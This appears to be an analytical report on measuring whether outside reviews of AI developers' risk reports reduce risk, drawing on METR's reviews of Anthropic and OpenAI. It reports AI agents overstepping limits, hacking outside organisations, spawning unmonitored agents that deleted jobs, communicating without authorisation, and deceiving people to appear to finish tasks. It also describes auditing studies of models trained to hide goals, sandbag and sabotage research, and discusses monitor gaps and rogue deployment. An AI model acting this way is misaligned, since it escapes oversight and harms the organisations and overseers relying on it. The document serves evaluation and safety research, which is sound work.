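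The November review of automated research used much more evidence because Anthropic had shared extensive internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

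METR published a longer study of the same question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the models appeared to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

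In May METR complained that Anthropic was ignoring partial acceleration, and six months later METR was measuring it with Anthropic's data. The August report also announces a new threshold for automated research. This is the most substantial response in the series, although the dates alone don't show that the May review prompted it.

The disagreement about the threshold will be a harder test of whether Anthropic acts on outside findings than any of the earlier complaints, because accepting METR's view could require Anthropic to do more than rewrite a paragraph. An evaluator should check Anthropic's next risk report to see whether the company now considers the threshold crossed and, if so, what it did in response.

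### What did the developers change?

A developer can respond to a review by changing a document's wording, a testing method, a safeguard, or a decision about training or releasing a model. A count of completed recommendations doesn't distinguish between these changes. The type of change is only a rough guide to its value, because a change of wording can correct an important factual error, as it did with the training pressure on Claude's chain of thought.

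Developers most often responded to these reviews by changing the wording of their reports. OpenAI clarified its assumptions about attackers and described the experts whose scores it used for comparison. The issues that METR dropped after Anthropic's March revision all concerned the report's arguments and information.

There is also good evidence that developers changed their methods, especially for gpt-oss. OpenAI added training data, created a new laboratory troubleshooting test from procedures that were not available online, replaced an outdated version of a virology test, and tried stronger software for running the model in cyber tests. These changes matter more than most of the edits to the text because they could have altered the result.

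There is little evidence that the findings led developers to change their safeguards. In its gpt-oss review, METR suggested one safeguard, which it considered low-priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. OpenAI had originally invited such suggestions in its guidelines but left them out of a later version. In March 2026, METR advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and to have several different AI models carry out important safety checks. METR's list of changes in the March revision includes nothing about either recommendation. Other kinds of review, such as the government institutes' tests before release and outside tests of developers' internal monitoring, are better placed to improve safeguards.

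None of these reviews is known to have changed a decision to release a model, but the reviewers had little opportunity to influence one, so this doesn't show that the developers ignored them. Opus 4.6 was already public when METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on it, and OpenAI had limited the gpt-oss reviewers to questions of method. The closest example of a changed training decision is Anthropic's plan to reduce pressure on the chain of thought. An evaluator would need the training records of later models to confirm that Anthropic carried it out.

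Developers sometimes respond to outside reviews in ways that don't correspond to any recommendation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during three misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic notified the organisation affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which turned up no other incident as serious. METR had not yet recommended anything, so it would get no credit for the discovery in a count of adopted recommendations.

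## Does a good report mean lower risk?

Reviewers can find a real flaw, publish it freely and persuade the developer to accept their advice, and still leave the world no safer. A review lowers risk only if all of these are true:

- It covers something that contributes to the risk.
- The reviewers find the flaw.
- The developer would not have fixed the flaw anyway.
- The developer acts on the finding.
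- The fix works.

### How each step can fail

If the main risk is outside the report's scope, for example in a model that only the company's staff use, the report could be entirely accurate and that risk would still be as large as before.

Reviewers may miss flaws within the scope of their review because they have too little time, access or skill. The developer's own staff have usually fixed the obvious flaws already, so the remaining ones tend to be hard to see.

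Reviewers also find flaws that the developer already knew about, or find less than it knew. The METR tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic discovered several new vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that none was as severe as "the ones we were already aware of". The remark is less reassuring than it sounds, because it implies that Anthropic knew of worse vulnerabilities and doesn't show that it had fixed them. If an outside report prompts a developer to repair a flaw it had known about for a year, the reviewers deserve credit for the repair, though not for the discovery.

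An evaluator also cannot assume that a developer would soon have found its own mistakes. For example, Anthropic tries to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, but it misconfigured the filters, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

The developer may then reject the recommendation or act on it too late. If it fixes a safeguard two months after launch, attackers have had two months to exploit the weakness.

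Finally, the fix may not work. Anthropic responded to METR's October 2025 request about training pressure on the chain of thought by suggesting steps for future models, and anyone who counted the request as accepted then would have recorded a success. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the chain of thought had still leaked into the calculation of rewards during training. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had earlier believed it had removed almost all the causes, but then found more.

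### A model with invented numbers

To see how the steps combine, multiply them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total risk in the area reviewed | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Chance that the reviewers find the flaw | 0.6 | 0.180 |
| Chance that the flaw would otherwise have stayed | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| Chance that the developer acts | 0.5 | 0.054 |
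| Share of the area's risk that the fix removes | 0.7 | 0.038 |

The review removes about 4% of total risk on average, although none of the five values looks especially bad. There is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5) that the review leads to a fix that would not have happened otherwise, and that fix removes 21% of total risk. The other 82% of the time, the review removes nothing. So an evaluator who studies a single review will probably find no effect, even if such reviews are well worth their cost on average.

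Suppose a funder could pay to improve one step. Better testing that raises the chance of finding the flaw from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the total reduction to 5.7%. Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it to 6.8%. The second gain is larger because the chance of action starts lower, so raising it to 0.9 multiplies the result by 1.8 rather than 1.5. If the two improvements cost about the same, the funder should get the reviewers a hearing with the board rather than buy them a better test.

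The review could cut total risk by at most 18%, even if the reviewers always found the flaw, the developer always acted and the fix removed all the risk in the area. This is because the review covers only 30% of the risk, and the developer would have fixed 40% of the flaws without it.

The steps also affect one another, so improving one lowers risk less than it seems to. Reviewers can raise their detection rate by concentrating on flaws that are easy to find, but the developer would have found many of those anyway. If detection rises to 0.9 while the chance that the flaw would otherwise have remained falls to 0.4, the reduction is still 3.8%. A developer can also act on more findings by choosing the easiest ones. If it acts 90% of the time but its fixes remove only 40% of the area's risk, the reduction is 3.9%, hardly better than before.

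### When reassurance raises the risk

These multiplications can never give a result below zero, but a review can make things worse. If its reassurance leads people to relax other checks, and this raises total risk by 4%, the increase cancels the 3.8% gain and leaves the world very slightly more dangerous than without the review.

A little carelessness would be enough to cause an increase of that size. In the example, the reviewers miss the flaw and issue a clean report in 40% of cases. If a clean report leads to laxer checks that raise total risk by 10%, the average increase is 4%. Missing the flaw then does harm in two ways, because the flaw stays in place and people stop looking for it.

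People who do less checking after a clean report may be acting sensibly on what they know. An engineer might cancel her own test of a safeguard because outsiders have just tested it. A second reviewer might leave the subject out to avoid duplication, and a regulator with six inspectors might send them to another company. None of these decisions is justified if the report rests on three days of work with a customer's account, but the engineer may not know that because she may have read only the summary.

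A test that the subject can cheat is especially likely to create false assurance. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem" on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. The cars passed, so for years buyers and officials had a reason not to look further.

An evaluator can estimate false assurance by looking at whether others relaxed their checks after the review. For example, the developer may have cut its own team's budget for that safeguard, or customers may have dropped their own restrictions. Asking people whether they felt reassured would be less useful, since reassurance does no harm if they keep checking.

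### What the model leaves out

The model does not count the benefit of deterrence, meaning the repairs a developer makes because it expects a review. How much these repairs help depends on how well the developer can predict the review's scope. If it knows that the reviewers will examine only the biological filter, the review gives it little reason to repair anything else.

The model also leaves out what others learn from a review. A published finding may help a lawmaker write a better rule, lead an insurer to raise a premium, or prompt another developer to look for the same flaw in its own systems. If five companies share a flaw and one review leads all five to fix it, counting only the benefit at the reviewed company misses most of the total. The model also omits the security risks of publishing findings and giving reviewers deep access.

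The model also leaves out time. It assumes the developer either would have fixed a flaw or would not have, when often the developer would have fixed it eventually. Finding a flaw a week early is worth much less than finding it a year early.

The model also doesn't account for attackers switching methods. Blocking one way of getting dangerous help from an AI system reduces risk less if another way is almost as easy. Despite these omissions, the model's result is useful, though more for seeing which step is weak than for ranking real reviews.

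### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows how hard these steps are to follow in a real case. METR published it on 19 May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The report assesses companies, not single models, and covers the month from 16 February. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

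METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

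The report covered the kind of AI use involved in the July incident, in which OpenAI, one of the four participants, was running the agents internally. The incident differed slightly from the event METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, for a test. But it had not permitted them to communicate with one another or to carry out the attack.

It is harder to say whether the report found something a developer could fix. The public conclusion is a general warning, but METR also wrote a private report for each company, which may have included specific faults.

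There is little public evidence that the companies responded before July. METR's executive summary and its June progress report describe the method and findings, but mention no changes that any of the four companies made as a result. The best evidence of action concerns Anthropic, where METR's tester had attacked the monitoring system. METR published an account of that work on 26 March, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic had patched some of the vulnerabilities by August. Without the patch dates, it is unclear whether the fixes came before the July incident.

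In late May, only days after METR published its warning, an internal team at OpenAI saw models communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated the significance of this. OpenAI acknowledges the lapse in its report on the Hugging Face attack. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress who has written to Anthropic about its security incidents, cites that report in a follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The lapse doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored METR, because the team that saw the messages may never have connected them with METR's report. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask who at OpenAI received METR's private report and what they changed between May and July.

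A different incident at Anthropic came closer to METR's scenario. According to the blog ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that no monitor covered, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover some employees and some work on sensitive clusters. The blog gives no date, so the incident can't be used to judge the response to METR's report either.

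METR's warning seems to have focused on the right problem, but we have too little evidence to say how much it reduced risk. The July incident does not prove that the warning had no effect, because METR had no authority over OpenAI's tests and nobody knows what would have happened without the report.

METR also made concessions that probably reduced the pressure on the companies to act. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Participants could redact or anonymise their confidential information, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. To maintain the good relations with companies that its work depends on, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant,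 and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, customers could not learn from the report which developer had the weakest monitoring.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, AI filters that read a conversation and block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The flaw lasted much longer than it should have, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

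The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no record of conversations that the filters would have flagged.

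Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search what the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That seems plausible, but the conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, since people read only 92 of them.

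Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it discovered the filter gap itself, after publishing its February risk report. Clubic doesn't explain how. In April, an outsider alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. One investigation may have led to the other, but neither Clubic nor The Next Web makes that connection, and the tip should not count as an outside discovery of the filter gap.

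The outside reviews closest to this safeguard did not check where the classifiers were running. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the February report's argument about AI research, not its argument about biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute tested the classifiers, and thezvi credits it with finding new ways past them more effectively than Anthropic's other sources did. But trying to defeat a filter only tests its strength where it is running, so it does not reveal that the filter is off somewhere else. The Next Web mentions no outside review of where the classifiers ran.

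An outside reviewer might easily have missed the gap even with the biological safeguards in scope. A tester with a customer's account would have seen the filter working. A reviewer who asked for records of flagged conversations would have found none from the contractors, and might have concluded that they had not misused the model. To find the gap, she would have needed a list of every route to the model. She could then have tested each route with a harmless request designed to trigger the filter. Doing this in August 2025, three months after the problem began, could have ended the exposure about eight months sooner.

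The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which rated the risk "very low". Anthropic now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed the rating to "low". The developer, not an outside reviewer, falsely reassured readers who relied on the original rating. But someone who heard only that METR had reviewed part of the report might have assumed that it had also checked the biological safeguards.

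Anthropic now has a way to commission a wider check. Version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework first set out in Anthropic (2023), took effect on 29 April 2026. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used this power for the August report when it came out. METR later reviewed that report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but again not the biological section. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist, so it would be sensible for the Trust's first request to cover where the company's safeguards are running.

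### Safety-washing

Critics can argue that voluntary reviews mainly improve the developer's reputation. *Safety-washing*, a term modeled on greenwashing, means using safety work to look responsible without becoming safer. A developer can invite respected outsiders, agree to a narrow scope and keep control of the confidential evidence. Reviewers who need to be invited back have a reason to accept such terms. The developer can then tell customers and lawmakers that independent experts have examined its models. This makes binding rules seem less urgent, and the developer has given up little but staff time.

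On this view, an ignored report can be worse than no report, because the developer benefits from having commissioned it. The concessions in METR's pilot give the argument some support. A company could take part and receive credit for openness, knowing that METR would try not to invite comparisons between the company and its competitors. But METR disclosed these concessions itself. It also told the public that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly escape human control on a small scale, which is hard to explain as advertising.

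The main reply to the critics is that a public finding can be useful even if the developer does nothing, because regulators and other developers can act on it. Rozenshtein and Brundage also discuss insurers, large customers and investors as possible sources of pressure. None of these groups needs the developer's agreement to use a published report.

Some evidence suggests that published information has these effects. In a letter of 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for details of three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies, and complained that the company had not released the logs. The follow-up letter used OpenAI's disclosures to press Anthropic on whether anyone at the company had noticed warning signs. The effect on rivals is clearer. According to thezvi, OpenAI's public failure prompted the large search of old transcripts in which Anthropic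 discovered its own three incidents, after missing them for months.

These examples only partly support the reply, because most of the information came from the developers. They show that lawmakers and rivals respond to published failures, but not that outside reviews reveal many failures that would otherwise have stayed secret. Disclosures also don't always get a response. Anthropic said it published the filter gap partly so that other developers would check for the same problem, but The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Some rivals may have checked privately. Even a response such as a letter from Congress reduces risk only if someone makes changes because of it.

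The reply is also weak for reviews whose findings stay private or are too vague to use. Another developer can act on "this setting turned off both the filter and its log" but can do very little with "we identified opportunities to strengthen safeguards". If the reviewed developer ignores a report that vague, nobody else is likely to use it either.

An evaluator who suspects safety-washing can compare the developer's publicity with the reviewers' own account of what they examined. If a company cites a six-week study of its test methods as evidence that its models are safe, it is claiming more than the reviewers found. The evaluator can also check whether the reviewers have corrected the company in public. A contract that forbids them to do so would be a good reason to distrust the publicity.

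## How can a review's effect be measured?

Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a review halves it. The chance of a year without a catastrophe then rises from 95% to 97.5%, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing about the review's effect from one such year. There are also only a handful of leading developers, and none can be compared with an otherwise identical developer that wasn't reviewed. Comparing one developer before and after its review doesn't isolate the review's effect, because its models, staff and safeguards would have changed anyway.

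Evaluators can measure parts of a review's effect by tracing whether it led to a particular fix, testing how many flaws the reviewers can find, or comparing things that were reviewed with things that were not. Most of these methods have to be set up before the review begins.

Suppose a developer's staff use AI agents, and a system monitors what the agents do. Outside reviewers test the monitor for six weeks and find that it doesn't cover agents started by other agents. Two months later, it covers them. Did the review cause the change?

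### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, an adviser on public-sector performance, developed *contribution analysis* for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. He describes it in *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide from ILAC, an initiative that promotes learning in agricultural research. The method starts from a *theory of change*, which sets out the steps by which a programme is supposed to produce its results and the assumptions behind each step.

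The work has six stages. The evaluator decides what question about cause and effect to answer and how sure the answer needs to be, then writes the theory of change. She gathers the evidence that already exists, assembles a provisional account of what the programme contributed, and looks for its weak points. Then she collects new evidence on those points and revises the account. For the monitoring review, the theory might look like this:

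| Expected step | Record that would confirm it | Rival explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers tell the head of monitoring about the gap by 1 March | A dated message or draft report | The developer's own staff had already reported it |
| The head of monitoring assigns engineers to close it | A ticket or work plan | An accident at another company prompted the work |
| The monitor covers the missing agents by 1 May | The code change and the monitor's logs | A scheduled upgrade would have covered them anyway |
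| The monitor notices misbehaviour by these agents | A repeated test with harmless imitations of misbehaviour | The second test was easier |
| Staff respond before an agent does damage | Incident records | Newer models misbehave less |

Mayne would infer that the review contributed if the theory was plausible from the start, the review took place as planned, the expected steps happened, and the evaluator has either ruled out other influences or recognized how much they contributed.

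How far down the table she needs to go depends on what earlier research has established. At the least demanding of Mayne's three levels, the evaluator only confirms that the programme delivered what it promised. That can be enough for a vaccination programme, because previous programmes have shown that vaccinated people become immune. Nobody has shown anything comparable for reports on AI safety, so counting delivered reports is not enough. The middle level also covers the developer's response, and the most demanding level adds the further effects in the last two rows.

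ILAC also advises evaluators to ask early whether an important contribution is plausible, given the size of the programme and of the problem. If two people spent three days on a minor product, spending months looking for their effect on catastrophic risk would waste money.

The method's main weakness is that an evaluator can make a theory fit whatever happened. Mayne lets evaluators revise the theory as they learn, which is reasonable, but they should keep a dated copy of the original so that readers can see what changed. Even a well-confirmed theory doesn't show how much the review contributed. For example, the head of monitoring may have acted because of both the report and an accident elsewhere, when neither alone would have persuaded her.

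### Process tracing

Contribution analysis requires evaluators to look for evidence but gives them little guidance on how much a given document should count. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), address this with *process tracing*, a method that grew out of the study of historical events. The researcher compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if the proposed explanation were true with how likely it would be otherwise, and treats the evidence as stronger when the difference is bigger.

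Suppose that before looking at the records, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the review caused the fix. She then searches for an internal ticket, dated after the reviewers reported the gap, that cites their finding as the reason for the work. She thinks such a ticket is 60% likely to exist if the review caused the fix, and 5% likely if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, finding the ticket gives a new probability of

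(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84.

In 1,000 such cases, the review would have caused the fix in 300, and 180 of those would have a ticket. Of the 700 cases in which it did not cause the fix, 35 would have a ticket anyway. The review would therefore have caused the fix in 180 of the 215 cases with a ticket, or 84%. If the evaluator searches and finds no ticket, the probability that the review caused the fix falls to 15%, because it would have done so in 120 of the 785 cases without one.

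The ticket is close to what process tracers call a *smoking gun*, meaning evidence that would be very unlikely under any other explanation. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true, so its absence counts heavily against the explanation. For instance, the engineers should have started work after the reviewers first mentioned the gap to someone. If they started two months earlier, the report can't have caused the fix, though the engineers may have acted because they knew a review was coming. Passing a hoop test proves little, since many changes that follow a review have other causes.

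Statements from people with an interest in the answer are usually weak evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the review caused a fix, and the developer then publishes a post thanking the reviewers for prompting it. If such a post is 90% likely when the review caused the fix and 80% likely when it didn't, reading it raises the evaluator's estimate only to about 33%.

The result is sensitive to the numbers used. If engineers at this company often cite outside reports to win approval for work they had already planned, a ticket citing the review might be 30% likely even when the review didn't cause the fix. Finding one would then raise the probability that the review caused the fix to only 46%. The evaluator can estimate how often this happens by sampling fixes that the developer had scheduled before the review and counting how many of their tickets cite it. If 2 of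 40 do, 5% is a reasonable figure.

She won't be able to check every number this way. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, but they think the numbers can still show exactly where people disagree. If a developer's safety lead says 90% and a sceptical funder says 40%, the two can compare their inputs and may find that they disagree only about how engineers write tickets.

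An evaluator can combine pieces of evidence by repeating the calculation, but only if they are independent. If an engineer reads the ticket before her interview and then repeats what it says, the ticket and the interview count as one piece of evidence. The final figure is a degree of confidence that the review had an effect. A probability of 84% is compatible with a fix that removed a great deal of risk or hardly any, so the evaluator needs to estimate the size of the effect separately, for example with the numerical risk model described earlier.

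### Planted flaws

Records can show what happened to the flaws that reviewers found, but not how many they missed. To learn that, someone outside the review team can hide a known number of flaws in a copy of the system, keep a sealed list, and compare it with the reviewers' report. The reviewers should also get some copies without planted flaws, because a team that reports problems everywhere would catch every planted flaw.

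AI researchers have run experiments of this kind, known as auditing games. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the scoring used in its training and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but four attempts at one hidden objective can't establish a detection rate. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

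A team can't play the same game again once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some models flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

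The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for looking inside the model helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best tools that only sent it text. Deep access therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, at least for an investigator that doesn't know how to use it well. The investigator often ignored useful tools, chased false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

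Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest. A review firm that quoted only its results on the easiest group could look more than twice as good as one that quoted only the hardest. Every model had something to find and the investigator had ten guesses, so these figures don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

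*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that false alarms were a serious problem when auditors looked for flaws in research projects rather than in models. One expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 flawed versions meant to reach the wrong conclusion. Twenty-five human auditors completed 104 audits of these 22 projects. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being flawed. For each audit they had 90 minutes, a full record of the work, and help from AI, and they could run their own experiments.

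The auditors did little better than guessing. In pairs of audits, one of a flawed project and one of a clean project, they gave the flawed project the higher probability of sabotage 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval ran from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have been unable to tell the two apart. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have, and 16 of the 33 flaws went completely undetected.

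Shenoy and colleagues also calculated what would happen if only 1% of projects were sabotaged and the auditors performed as they had in the experiment. If a company investigated every project that an auditor thought had more likely than not been sabotaged, about 98% of its investigations would be of honest work.

A team with six weeks might do much better than one with ninety minutes, but the experiment shows that competent people with good access can miss most of the problems. Reviewers who want readers to trust a clean report therefore need some evidence of their own detection rate.

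A high detection rate for planted flaws would not prove that the reviewers find most natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour may leave clearer traces than ordinary training that accidentally produces a bad tendency. Reviewers who know that something is hidden will also keep looking after others would have stopped, and the test can't include kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of. Natural flaws may be easier to find in one respect, though, because an expert who plants a flaw tries to hide it, while someone who misconfigures a filter does not.

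A test with only a few planted flaws also gives an imprecise estimate of a team's detection rate. If a team catches 8 out of 10, its true rate for flaws of that sort could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Planted flaws are most useful for identifying poor reviewers and for comparing teams on the same task. If a team misses 7 out of 10, a report from that team that finds no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

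In the monitoring review, the evaluator could ask one trusted engineer to set up a copy of the monitor that ignores a few groups of harmless test agents. The engineer shouldn't weaken the live system, and someone else should confirm afterwards that it contains none of the planted flaws.

### Two reviewers and the flaws neither found

One can also estimate how many flaws a review missed without planting any. Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks. Software engineers apply the method by having two people inspect the same program separately and treating a flaw that both find as a marked fish caught again.

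Suppose one reviewer lists 12 flaws in the monitor, another lists 10, and 6 flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found. If she also found half of all the flaws, the total is 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, so here it is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Between them the reviewers found 16 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found.

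This reasoning assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 30 flaws, ten of which occur only when agents write in a programming language that neither reviewer knows. Of the other 20, one reviewer finds 60% and the other finds 50%. They would still expect to find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, and would still estimate that 4 remain, when 14 actually do. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because flaws that neither reviewer could have found don't affect the figures used to calculate it.

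On one project in the sabotage experiment, four of five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, and the fifth partly identified it. None of them found the project's other two major flaws. If any two of those four had compared their results, the formula would have estimated a total of one major flaw instead of three.

AI reviewers also miss some of the same problems. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten AI models could rediscover real security flaws in software. When given some context, all ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found another 11. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C. A developer that adds a second AI reviewer may therefore learn much less than it expects.

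In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the method on records from real inspections of software requirements documents and found that its estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas they tried was accurate enough. They recommend a more complicated formula that allows for some flaws being harder to find than others.

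Few AI developers will pay for four separate reviews, so it matters whether two are useful. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated inspections by two people and tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. The best formula corrects for small samples and gives about 19 flaws in the example above instead of 20. Using it led to better decisions than never inspecting again, which was the usual practice at the time. Two reviewers can therefore reasonably use the method to decide whether to keep looking, but they shouldn't publish "four flaws remain" as a finding.

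The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers divide the system between them or use very different methods, because they will then find fewer of the same flaws. With only 2 flaws in common, the formula gives a total of 60. The count of shared flaws also depends on judgement, since two reports may describe the same flaw in different words. Counting 7 shared flaws instead of 6 cuts the estimated number of unfound flaws from 4 to about 2, and counting 5 raises it to 7. Someone other than the reviewers should match the flaws, and the reviewers should hand in their lists before they talk to each other.

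The second review can be valuable for the flaws it finds, even if the estimate is unreliable. In the sabotage experiment, the average auditor scored 22% for identifying flaws, with half marks for a partial answer. Taking the better of two auditors' answers on each flaw raised this to 34%, and pooling every audit of a project raised it to 47%. The two higher figures assume that whoever reads the audits can tell right answers from wrong ones.

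### Forecasts and decisions recorded in advance

A review may change what people believe before it changes what they do, and sometimes it changes only their beliefs. People remember their earlier opinions badly, especially opinions that would now make them look foolish, so the evaluator should get those opinions in writing before the review.

Before the monitoring review, the evaluator could ask the head of monitoring and a few others to estimate the probability that the monitor will miss a serious incident in the next six months. They would also write down their current plans, such as letting agents work overnight without supervision from April. They would answer again after reading the report. If the plan changes to supervised work only, the evaluator has much better evidence of the review's effect than a manager's later recollection that the report was "very influential".

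The developer should also hand over a sealed, dated list of the flaws it already knows about and the fixes it has scheduled. Anthropic, for example, claimed that it already knew of worse vulnerabilities than METR's tester had found. With such a list, anyone allowed to open it could check that claim within minutes. Each entry should describe the flaw precisely enough for an engineer to reproduce it, because a developer could otherwise pad the list with vague entries.

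People can change their minds during a review for reasons unrelated to it. If a rival has a serious accident in the fourth week, everybody may become more worried. It helps to ask the same people about a safeguard that the review doesn't cover. If their risk estimates rise by 20 percentage points for the monitor under review and by 15 for the other safeguard, the review probably accounts for little of the change.

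A review can also change people's minds without making their judgments more accurate. Shenoy and colleagues had their auditors write down their probabilities after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The auditors' ability to tell flawed projects from clean ones rose from 51% to 59% on the measure described above, but the uncertainty was so large that the extra time may not have helped. An evaluator can score forecasts once the outcome is known by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, so someone who moved from 20% to 60% on an incident that did occur improves from 0.64 to 0.16. A single forecast can be right by luck, so the evaluator needs dozens of questions that will resolve within a year. Catastrophes are too rare to use for this, but missed test attacks and emergency patches are common enough.

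### Comparing developers

With all of these methods, an evaluator studies one developer. An evaluator who studies several can use those not yet reviewed to estimate what would have happened at the others without a review.

Suppose a reviewed developer's monitor catches 60% of simulated misbehaviour on a standard test before the review and 80% six months later. At a second developer, which had no review, the figure rises from 50% to 62%. The first developer improved by 20 points and the second by 12, so the estimated effect of the review is 8 points. This calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both developers would have improved by the same amount without a review, though they can start at different levels.

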